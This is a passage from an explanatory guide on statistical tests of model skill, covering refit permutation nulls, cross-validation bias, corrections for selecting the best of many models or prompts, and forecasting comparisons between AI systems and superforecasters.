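| 5 | 0.26 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.53 | over 99% |

Fitting even one predictor doubles the error rate, because the fitted slope turns a negative correlation into a positive one. Adjusted R² corrects R² on average for a plain linear regression, but it doesn't account for variable selection or tuning.

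### The refit null

The remedy is to give chance the same opportunity to fit:

1. Write the whole procedure as one program that takes the predictors and outcomes and returns a score. Include scaling, variable selection, tuning and any choice between types of model.
2. Run it on the real data.
3. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, leaving each case's predictors together.
4. Run the whole program again and record the score.
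5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then compute the p-value with the +1 rule.

If the outcomes are exchangeable, this p-value is valid for the same reason as in an ordinary shuffle test, since the same program produces the real and shuffled scores.

A randomisation test has to repeat every step that uses the outcomes each time it shuffles them. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 gene measurements for each of 20 patients and fits a model using the ten genes most strongly correlated with the outcome. Even if no gene is related to the outcome, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.7 in size. The researcher has to select ten genes again for each shuffle, because refitting the model with the original ten would compare real outcomes that were used to select the genes with shuffled outcomes that were not.

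Ciszewski, Söhl and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for no effect in regression problems*, formally justify refitting. Their null hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of every prediction function the model could produce. They tested a neural network on an outcome that depended almost entirely on two inputs, drawing ten data sets of ten cases each and shuffling each one 200 times. In five of the ten data sets, the network fitted at least one shuffled version better than the real one. In another example, it fitted two of 200 shuffled versions better than the real data, which gives a p-value of 3/201, or 0.015. The network had found a real relationship, which its R² alone couldn't have shown.

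They also applied the test to tennis serves by seven professional players wearing motion sensors. A linear regression and a neural network both passed when predicting ball speed, but neither did when predicting an index combining speed and accuracy. The speed result may be partly due to differences between players. Each player hit about 48 serves, and the published procedure shuffles all the serves together, so a model could do well by distinguishing players with faster serves from the others. Shuffling within players would remove that advantage.

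Ciszewski and colleagues refit the model for each shuffle but keep the same tuning settings. This is valid if the analyst fixed the settings in advance, but if the analyst chose them to suit the real outcomes, the comparison unfairly favours the real data.

### Chance is below zero in cross-validation

*Cross-validation* divides the cases into groups called folds and predicts each fold with a model fitted to the others. In *leave-one-out* cross-validation, every fold is a single case. Because no model is fitted to the cases it predicts, the fit can't inflate the score directly, but the chance level still isn't zero.

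Suppose a forecaster predicts each of the ten Aprils by averaging the other nine. The wettest year had 9 cm and the others average 5.67 cm. The driest had 3 cm and the others average 6.33 cm. Leaving out a wet year always lowers the average of the rest, so the predictions fall in a straight line as the observations rise, and the correlation is exactly −1. Each error is n/(n − 1) times the observation's distance from the overall mean. The cross-validated R², meaning the coefficient of efficiency here, is therefore

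R² = 1 − (n/(n − 1))²

This is −0.23 for 10 cases, −0.11 for 20 and −0.02 for 100. *A note on adjusting R² for using with cross-validation* (Žliobaitė and Tatti, 2016) proves the formula and proposes a corrected R² that compares the model's squared errors with those of the leave-one-out average. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) proves that even with larger folds, the correlation stays negative unless all the folds have the same average outcome.

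Adding useless predictors lowers the expected score further. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives an approximate formula for leave-one-out linear regression:

expected R² ≈ (nψ − 1)/(n − 1), where ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(q + 1)/((n − q − 1)D)

Here ρ² is the share of variance that the predictors explain in the population. D measures how evenly the cases influence the fit. Its maximum is 1, and it falls if a few cases have extreme predictor values. With five useless predictors, 20 cases and D = 1, the expected leave-one-out R² is −0.50, while the same regression would have an average R² of 0.26 on its own training data. The predictors would have to explain about 34% of the variance for the expected leave-one-out R² to reach zero.

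Classifiers have the same problem. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, trained several on random data. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, but logistic regression averaged 0.23. Removing a positive case makes positives slightly rarer in the training data, so a model that mostly predicts the base rate gives that case a lower score. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour method, which relied less on the base rate, averaged 0.48.

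One remedy is to remove one random training case of the opposite class each time, which keeps the class balance constant. On 49 public data sets, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The gains were much smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021, for four published medical models.

Shuffling the finished held-out predictions gives a null model centred on a correlation of zero. This is wrong for cross-validated scores, because useless models usually score below zero. The predictions also depend on each other, because their training sets overlap. *Predicting depressed and elevated mood symptomatology in bipolar disorder* describes this dependence in a study that predicted symptom scores from brain connections. The researchers shuffled the symptom scores 5,000 times and repeated the leave-one-out analysis each time, so that any bias in the cross-validation would affect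 the results for real and shuffled scores alike.

### Predicting Parkinson's symptoms from brain scans

Andrade (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Predicts Parkinson's Disease Severity Using Motion-Corrected QSM MRI*, used a refit null with *nested cross-validation*, in which outer folds measure performance and inner folds within each training set are used to choose the model's settings. Andrade predicted a clinician's rating of movement problems in 28 participants, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Andrade tried 13 combinations of brain measurements and clinical variables with four types of model, and kept the type with the highest R² for each combination.

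To test each of the 13 winners, Andrade shuffled the ratings among the participants 200 times and reran the whole nested cross-validation, including the tuning. Three of the results were:

| Predictors | Cross-validated R² | Shuffles at least as good | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 brain measurements and 6 clinical variables | 0.454 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 135 measurements of brain activity | 0.138 | 1 | 0.010 |
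| 6 clinical variables | 0.023 | 9 | 0.0498 |

The first p-value is 1/201, the lowest that 200 shuffles can give. In the last row, the model scored higher than 191 of the 200 shuffles, although its R² of 0.023 is barely better than a constant forecast. It would look like a failure if the chance level were assumed to be zero.

That last result may have a different explanation. Andrade used stratified folds and kept them the same for every shuffle. If the stratification was based on the ratings, the folds had similar average ratings only before shuffling. With 28 people and five folds, always predicting the training average gives an R² of about −0.08 when the folds are random, but close to 0 when they are balanced. The real data would then have had an advantage larger than the R² of 0.023. Stratifying again after each shuffle would prevent this.

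The shuffles also left out the choice between four types of model. The real R² is the best of four, but Andrade compared it with shuffled results for only the winning type, which makes the p-value too small.

### Shuffling outcomes or shuffling features

Refit nulls have been common in medical research for some time. Golland and Fischl used one in 2003 to test classifiers that separated two groups of medical scans. Ojala and Garriga compared this test with one that shuffles the predictors instead of the outcomes in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (2010).

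One test shuffles the class labels and retrains the classifier. A small p-value is evidence of a link between the features and the classes. A second test keeps the labels and shuffles the values of each feature separately within each class. This preserves each feature's distribution in every class but removes the connections between features within a class. A small p-value in this test is evidence that the classifier benefits from those connections.

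For example, suppose half the patients with a disease have two symptoms and the other half have neither, while every healthy person has exactly one of the two. Each symptom occurs in half of each group, so neither is informative alone, but together they identify the disease perfectly. A classifier can do no better than guess after the labels are shuffled, or after each symptom is shuffled separately within each group.

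| How the features relate to the classes | Shuffled labels | Features shuffled within classes |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | large p | large p |
| Each is informative, with no link between them within a class | small p | large p |
| They are informative only in combination | small p | small p |

A large p-value in the second test doesn't mean that the classifier predicts poorly. Suppose two thermometers measure the same fever and almost always agree. Shuffling their readings separately within each class makes them independent evidence, which can make the shuffled data easier to classify than the real data. The second test helps decide whether a model needs to combine features in a complicated way, but only the first tests whether it predicts better than chance.

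### Random records of where a species lives

Models of species' ranges often use records of where people have seen a species, with no reliable records of where it is absent. There are then no outcomes to shuffle. Warren and colleagues describe several null models that replace the real records with the same number of random points in the study area and refit the model with the same settings and environmental data. They differ in how they score the result, usually with the AUC:

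| Null model | Trained on | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
| Raes and ter Steege (2007) | random points | the same random points |
| Bohl and colleagues (2019) | random points | real records withheld from the real model |
| Warren and colleagues (2016) | random points | other random points |

Raes and ter Steege's version measures how much agreement the fitting creates, because a flexible model can fit a climate pattern even to random points. It keeps the sample size, the fitting method and the structure of the climate map the same. A model that passes the test fits its own records better than fitting alone would explain, but the test doesn't measure how well the model would predict new records.

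Bohl and colleagues' version is closer to that question. It tests whether a model trained on real records predicts withheld real records better than models trained on random points do. But a model can also pass because of where observers searched. If they mostly searched near roads, the training and withheld records will both be mostly near roads, while the random points won't. In Warren and colleagues' version, the models trained on random points are also tested on random points, so the real species is compared with an imaginary one that has no preference for any climate or place.

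Analysts can reduce the bias from observers by drawing the random points from places where people collected records. The R function that Hijmans documents in *Random null model* takes a table of environmental conditions at such places. Its default of 25 repetitions is too low, because the p-value can't fall below 1/26, or about 0.038. All three null models also place points independently, so they don't preserve spatial autocorrelation.

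### The best of twenty useless models

A refit null is valid for only one fitting procedure. If an analyst tests 20 independent, useless models, each has a 5% chance of reaching p = 0.05 or less. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each of 20 models would then need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. For Andrade's 13 tests the threshold would be 0.0038, lower than any p-value that 200 shuffles can produce. Reaching it would take at least 259 shuffles. Andrade gave this limited resolution as one reason for not correcting the p-values.

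The *maximum-statistic correction* avoids this problem by treating the selection as part of the procedure:

1. Score every candidate model on the real data and note the best score.
2. Shuffle the outcomes once and score every candidate on the same shuffled outcomes, refitting the models that need it.
3. Record only the best of these scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and count how often the best shuffled score is at least as good as the best real one.

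The candidates must include every model the analyst tried, not just those in the final report. Applying the same shuffle to every candidate preserves any similarity between them, so near-copies of a model raise the p-value only slightly.

In the five-pair example, the model that predicted 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 had an MSE of 40 and a p-value of 5/120, or 0.042. Suppose the analyst had also tried a model that predicted 20, 10, 40, 30, 50, with an MSE of 80, and reported only the better one. In 8 of the 120 orderings of the observations, at least one of the two models has an MSE of 40 or less, so the corrected p-value is 0.067. A Bonferroni correction would double the original p-value to 0.083, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two models make similar predictions.

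*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applied the correction to a search through 1,089 locations inside a language model for the one that best represented demographic identity. The researchers recorded the highest correlation anywhere in the model after each shuffle. They also chose locations using part of the data, scored them on the rest, and reported those held-out scores as their main results.

### Ibex and reindeer

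Ecologists often fit many models to data on one animal population and choose between them with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. AIC ranks the models but doesn't show whether any of them is useful. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (Wheatcroft, 2020) cites a survey of 119 papers that used such criteria, and only 55 of them also reported an absolute measure of fit.

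Wheatcroft's test is a maximum-statistic correction that records the best AIC among the candidate models after each shuffle. In simulations with 20 random outcomes and useless predictors, testing only the best model produced more false positives as the number of candidates grew, though the increase was slower when the models shared predictors. The corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

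Wheatcroft then tested 20 published models of the ibex population in Italy's Gran Paradiso National Park from 1956 to 2000. No shuffle of the data produced a best model as good as the best model for the real data. The paper gives the number of shuffles as "2¹⁶ = 16384", but 2¹⁶ is 65,536. With either number, the p-value is below 0.0001.

Population models may meet this standard fairly easily. The ibex models predicted growth from one year to the next, and many used the current population as a predictor. Any population that fluctuates around a steady level tends to shrink after a high count and grow after a low one. Shuffling the growth rates breaks this link, so a model can pass without the snow data that many of the candidates also used.

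In the second example, Wheatcroft compared 16 models of wild reindeer in Norway's Hardangervidda National Park, using a small-sample version of AIC and a cross-validated score for probability forecasts. Wheatcroft also repeated the test without the six best models to show how it can fail.

| Candidates | Corrected p-value, AIC | Corrected p-value, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 models | 0.0083 | 0.0016 |
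| Without the six best | 0.066 | 0.19 |

Some of the ten remaining models were significant individually, with p-values as low as 0.013, but that isn't surprising for the best of ten.

The correction can be stricter than Bonferroni. The best of the 16 models had an individual p-value of 0.0002 on both scores, so Bonferroni would have given about 0.003, below the 0.0083 in the table. This probably happened because some models' AIC values vary more by chance than others', and those models produce most of the best shuffled scores. Converting each model's score to a p-value before taking the best makes the scores comparable across models. Peter Westfall and Stanley Young's 1993 method, on which Wheatcroft's test is based, works this way.

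These p-values come from the preprint, whose procedure discarded shuffles that left any outcome in its original place. Discarding them makes the test invalid, although the effect should be small here. In the published version, Wheatcroft describes using ordinary shuffles.

### The best of many prompts

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody trains a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about researchers who try several prompts with one language model on the same labelled texts and report the best accuracy. Part of the best prompt's score is probably due to luck, an effect statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

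Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of m prompts with the best of m random guessers. If F(j) is the probability that one guesser gets at most j of n questions right, the probability that all m guessers do so is F(j)ᵐ. The expected best accuracy is therefore

(1/n) Σ j·[F(j)ᵐ − F(j − 1)ᵐ]

where j runs from 0 to n. For 100 yes-or-no questions, one guesser averages 50%, but the best of ten averages about 57.5%.

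"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" reports tests of six small language models on 16 tasks, with one, two or four worked examples in the prompt. For each of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, it keeps the best of up to 200 prompts. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline, the expected accuracy of one random guesser, in 255 cases. It beat the stronger baseline, the expected highest accuracy among as many random guessers as there were prompts, in only 199, so 22% of the apparent successes failed the stricter test. In three sets of published results from other researchers, the share was 3% to 10%. The models in two of those sets performed well with only ten prompts each, while the third set used 320 prompts but had 1,000 questions per task.

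Beating the stronger baseline isn't the same as being statistically significant, because the best of ten guessers will exceed its own average about half the time. Yauney and Mimno also give a p-value for the best score, 1 − F(j − 1)ᵐ. For 100 yes-or-no questions:

| Right answers by the best prompt | p-value, one guesser | p-value, best of ten guessers |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.028 | 0.25 |
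| 64 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

They also checked which baseline better predicted whether the winning prompt would beat guessing on held-out questions. The ordinary baseline was right 82% of the time and the stronger one 79%, but the ordinary one gave many more false positives. The stronger baseline is better when a false claim of success would be harmful.

The formula assumes independent guessers, but one language model will often give the same answer to different prompts. Ten prompts that always produce identical answers amount to one attempt, so the stronger baseline would be too strict for them. Yauney and Mimno leave this problem for future work.

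A maximum-statistic shuffle can correct for selecting the best prompt on the same questions used to test it, when all the questions have the same answer options. The analyst saves every prompt's answers, shuffles the correct answers among the questions, rescores all the prompts and records the best score. The analyst doesn't need to run the language model again, provided that nobody used the correct answers to write the prompts. A prompt that makes the model always say "yes" also doesn't count as better than chance, even if most of the correct answers are "yes".

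### Correcting the winning score

A corrected p-value doesn't correct the winning score, which is still too high on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studied this in rankings of language models. One simulation compared two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 independent tasks. By the normal approximation, the better model scores higher only about 55% of the time, and the winner's score is about 1.3 points too high on average. The researchers could reduce this inflation, but models this close remained hard to rank.

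*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured how much selection inflates scores when a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system scored them on a small set of questions. The researchers then tested the highest-scoring version on up to 600 new questions that had played no part in the selection. The share of its lead that remained on the new questions was about what a simple model of random error predicts.

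If true accuracy and measurement error both follow bell curves, that share is

variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance of measurement error)

Suppose the versions' true accuracies are around 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 64 questions, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6.25 points, so only about 19% of the winner's lead over the average version is real. With 256 questions, the share rises to about 48%. Scoring the winner once on fresh questions removes the bias without having to estimate either variance.

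## Reading and reporting the result

### What a small p-value supports

A small p-value is evidence against only the null model tested. If that null shuffles the values, a small p-value supports the claim that predictions and observations are linked, as long as the values are exchangeable. A null that draws random predictions with a stated mean and variance allows a weaker conclusion, because a small p-value then supports only the claim that the tested predictions aren't draws of that kind.

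The p-value differs from the probability that the model has no skill. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 models, 100 of which have real skill, and the test detects skill 80% of the time. At the 5% level, 80 skilled models pass, and so do 45 of the 900 unskilled ones. So 45 of the 125 models that pass, or 36%, have no skill.

The p-value also does not measure accuracy, which is why the model of the coastal well could pass with an efficiency of −1.2. Mason makes this point with Finley's tornado forecasts, whose p-value against random guessing was about 10⁻³². If Finley's record had been a tenth as long, with ten warnings and five tornadoes, all predicted, the p-value would have been about 2 × 10⁻⁸. That is some 10²⁴ times as large, even though these forecasts would have missed no tornadoes and the real ones missed two in five. A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the quality of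 the forecasts, so it is a poor way to compare records of different lengths.

With enough cases, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant. For example, a correlation of 0.017 is significant at the 5% level with 10,000 independent pairs, but a linear forecast with that correlation explains only about 0.03% of the variance.

A model's score does not measure its usefulness. *Forecast verification* gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little value. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most measures, yet can help a forecaster write a public warning.

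A small p-value doesn't confirm the theory behind a model. A model that predicted a river's flow from umbrella sales would probably pass a shuffle test, because rain affects both.

### What a large p-value means

A large p-value may mean that the model has no skill or that there were too few cases to detect it. The analyst can work out beforehand how many cases a test needs. For a true correlation r, a one-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power with about

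n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/artanh r)² + 3

independent pairs, where artanh r = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal table and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The formula assumes that both lists roughly follow bell curves.

| True correlation | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 618 |
| 0.2 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.7 | 12 |

With ten Aprils, a forecaster whose true correlation was 0.3 would pass the test about one time in five. Autocorrelation raises the number of cases needed. If each prediction has a correlation of 0.7 with the previous prediction, and the same is true of the observations, about 200 pairs provide as much information as 68 independent ones.

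Comparing two good forecasters takes even more data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beat a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions. By the normal approximation, detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 620 questions.

Mason recommends reporting a confidence interval, which gives the range of scores compatible with the data. A common way to find one is the *bootstrap*:

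1. Draw n cases at random from the n real ones, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep each prediction with its own observation.
3. Compute the fit statistic for the new sample.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Shuffling breaks the pairing between forecasts and observations, which shows how well useless forecasts would score. The bootstrap estimates how much the score of the actual forecasts might vary from one sample to another, so it keeps each forecast with its observation. For the Brisbane rainfall forecasts, which had a correlation of 0.35, Mason's bootstrap gave an interval from −0.13 to 0.63. For the ten Aprils, the textbook formula for a correlation gives an interval from −0.15 to 0.87, so the forecaster might have no skill or a great deal. Reporting only "p = 0.07, not significant"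 doesn't convey this.

### Benchmarks that are harder to beat than chance

Beating shuffled predictions is a minimal test, because hardly anyone without a model would use them. Most would instead use the seasonal average or assume that nothing will change. *Forecast verification* says that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology, and suggests the long-term average as one alternative.

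If E is the model's coefficient of efficiency and E_b is the benchmark's, the model's skill relative to the benchmark is

skill = 1 − MSE/(MSE of the benchmark) = (E − E_b)/(1 − E_b)

At the weather station where winters averaged 0 °C and summers 20 °C, a model that always predicts the seasonal average has an efficiency of 100/109, or 0.92. A model with a seemingly excellent efficiency of 0.93 therefore has a skill of only 0.15 relative to the seasonal average.

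Hydrologists have found that even the meaning of zero is easy to get wrong. Many of them now use the *Kling–Gupta efficiency* in place of the coefficient of efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (s_p/s_o − 1)² + (P̄/Ō − 1)²)

In 2019 Wouter Knoben, Jim Freer and Ross Woods pointed out that a constant forecast of the average flow has a KGE of 1 − √2, or about −0.41, rather than zero. Its mean is right, but its standard deviation is zero and its correlation counts as zero. A model with a KGE of −0.2 may therefore be better than the average flow, though many readers would take the minus sign to mean that it is worse. Knoben has since argued for comparing hydrological models with a set of simple benchmarks, which seems better than looking for one threshold that suits every river.

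For maps of land use, the natural benchmark is a map that predicts no change. Suppose 5 of the 100 squares on a map turn from forest to farmland. A model predicts 5 changes and gets 2 right, so it misses 3 changes and predicts 3 that don't happen.

| Prediction | Squares right |
|---|---|
| Five changes placed at random | 90.5 on average |
| The model | 94 |
| No change | 95 |

Random placement would find two or more of the changed squares only about 2% of the time, so the model beats chance. But it is less accurate than a map that predicts no change, because it has more false alarms than correctly predicted changes.

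In 2008 Robert Gilmore Pontius and colleagues examined 13 applications of nine published land-change models. In 12 of the 13, the area of error was larger than the area of correctly predicted change. A model could have this much error and still beat a map of no change, because missed changes count as errors in both maps. But a high percentage of correct squares was weak evidence that a model could predict change, because most of the land had stayed the same. Pontius and colleagues also calculated the *figure of merit*, which is the area of correctly predicted change divided by the area where change was observed, predicted or both. In the example, it is 2/8, or 25%. The applications with the highest figures of merit tended to be in places with more net change.

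A similar benchmark for regression models in ecology is a model with no explanatory variables. The survey of 119 papers that Wheatcroft cites recommended always including one among the candidate models.

### Testing a lead over a benchmark

A benchmark forecast, whether constant, seasonal or no-change, has no reference distribution. The uncertainty comes from which cases were observed, because a different ten years of data might have favoured the benchmark. The usual solution is a paired test, which compares the model with the benchmark case by case.

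For the ten Aprils, the benchmark is the constant forecast of 6 cm.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, constant | 4 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error, forecaster | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecaster's lead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The leads add up to 8, so the forecaster's MSE is lower by 0.8. A *sign-flipping test* estimates how often a lead this large would arise by luck:

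1. Give each year's lead a plus or minus sign at random, with equal probability.
2. Add up the leads.
3. Repeat, and count how often the total is at least as large as the real one.

Five of the leads are not zero, so there are 32 combinations of signs. Eight of them give a total of 8 or more, so the p-value is 8/32, or 0.25. Bootstrapping the ten leads gives a 95% interval of about −0.8 to 2.5 for the difference in MSE. The forecaster's advantage over the constant could easily be luck.

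The null hypothesis is different from the shuffle's. A shuffle tests whether the predictions are unrelated to the observations, while a paired test checks whether the model and the benchmark are equally accurate on average. An unbiased forecaster needs some skill just to tie with the average, because predictions that vary add s_p² to the MSE. By the formula for the MSE, the correlation needed for a tie is

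r = s_p/(2s_o)

This is 0.32 for the ten Aprils. If the forecaster's true correlation were 0.2, the predictions would pass a shuffle test given enough years, but would be less accurate than the constant.

Sign-flipping assumes that, if the two forecasts are equally accurate, each is as likely as the other to lead by any given amount. The bootstrap doesn't require that symmetry but is unreliable with few cases. With only ten years, both results are rough.

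Pairing matters because two forecasters usually find the same cases difficult. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people in 2024 on 200 questions about future events. The 39 *superforecasters*, people with strong records of accurate prediction, had a Brier score of 0.096 (95% interval 0.076 to 0.116). The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 (0.099 to 0.146). The intervals overlap, and treating the scores as independent would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.1. Karger and colleagues instead bootstrapped the differences between the two and found p < 0.001. Overlapping intervals therefore do not reliably indicate that two forecasters are equally good.

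### Language models, people and the market price

AI systems have since caught up with the superforecasters. ForecastBench continues as a public leaderboard, with new questions every two weeks. Its "dataset" questions are drawn from sources such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts, and its "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

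The leaderboard uses the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. A paired test should use the Brier scores instead of the index, because the index for a single question depends on the absolute error, and averaging it over questions would reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence.

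*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score someone would get by copying the market price that ForecastBench supplies with each market question. The table gives the figures for 11 August 2026, adjusted for question difficulty. The last two rows follow from the expected Brier scores of random forecasts.

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
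| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Copying the supplied price | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| ForecastBench's own language-model runs, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The same runs, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Always 50% | 50.0 | 0.250 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 42.3 | 0.333 |
| A coin toss between 0% and 100% | 29.3 | 0.500 |

The language models that received the market price scored far better than random numbers or a constant 50%, but worse than if they had repeated the price unchanged. A comparison with chance alone would not have shown the second result. A constant 50% is a very weak benchmark here because half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

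The superforecasters' skill also depends on the benchmark. On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, their unadjusted Brier score was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003. Their skill is 0.67 relative to a constant forecast of 50% but 0.17 relative to the market.

Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price. After a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price the forecasters were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days later. This makes the benchmark somewhat harder to beat than the price the forecasters could have copied.

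Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the price. Dominus argues that these need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high rank on the same leaderboard, probably on many of the same questions. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* similarly argues that, with enough entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells human forecasts, but the statistical point is correct.

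The Forecasting Research Institute's own p-value for Cassi, 0.41, came from a test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate, not whether Cassi beats chance. A p-value this large means that the data didn't separate the two. Showing that they are equally accurate would require more, such as an equivalence test or an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. The comparison is also no longer paired, because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions. The difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it adds uncertainty.

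The adjustment also makes index values from different dates hard to compare. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the average question in the pool had become harder. Their forecasts hadn't changed, and their lead over the market price was the same. A quoted score should therefore include its date and the benchmark's score on that date.

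A tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus allows a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. By the normal approximation, this implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from 6.0 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. The result is informative despite its large p-value, because the interval excludes a human lead as large as the 17.7 and 20.0 points of early 2025. It does not exclude a five-point lead for either side.

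In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The best systems are mostly specialised, and general-purpose models are about six months behind.

### Questions that share a cause

These tests all assume that the cases are independent, but forecasting questions often share a cause. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the American stock market will reach a record high and whether the country will enter a recession. A forecaster who is wrong about one will often be wrong about the other, so two such questions provide less evidence than two unrelated ones.

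ForecastBench also collects forecasts of the same quantity on up to eight dates. Karger and colleagues' comparison with people had 200 questions but 498 scored forecasts, of which 422 were for dataset questions at four time horizons. If one forecaster's leads over another on the same question had a correlation of 0.5 between dates, those 422 forecasts would be equivalent to about 169 independent ones under the formula for groups.

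The remedy is to treat each group of related questions as a unit. A sign-flipping test then flips all the leads in a group together, and a bootstrap draws whole groups. Both need a reasonable number of groups. With only four, there are 16 combinations of signs, so the p-value from a sign-flipping test can't fall below 0.06. The analyst should choose the groups before looking at the scores, because it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that gives the preferred answer.

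A shuffle test should likewise keep the outcomes of related questions together, as a block shuffle does.

### What to report

The report should give enough detail for a reader to repeat the test and judge whether the null model was suitable. The table lists what to include, with the ten Aprils as an example.

| Item | Ten Aprils |
|---|---|
| Cases | 10 Aprils at one station, treated as exchangeable |
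| Fit statistic | MSE, 2.2 cm² |
| What was randomised | The order of the predictions |
| What was preserved | The observations, and the mean (6 cm) and variance (1.2 cm²) of the predictions |
| Mean and standard deviation of the null scores | 4.2 and 1.26 cm² |
| Number of runs | All 3,628,800 orderings |
| p-value | 0.07, one-sided |
| Effect size | Correlation of 0.53, 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.87 |
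| Benchmark result | A constant 6 cm has an MSE of 3.0 cm². The forecaster's lead is 0.8, 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.5, sign-flipping p = 0.25 |
| Models and statistics tried | One model; MSE chosen in advance |
| Conclusion | Weak evidence of a link with rainfall; too few years to tell whether the forecasts are better than the average |

For a random sample of shuffles, the report should also give the random seed. For a drawn null, it should state the distribution, its mean and variance, and the records they came from. For a refit null, it should list every step the analyst repeated, including variable selection and tuning. Publishing the pairs is better still, because readers can try a null model or benchmark the analyst didn't consider.
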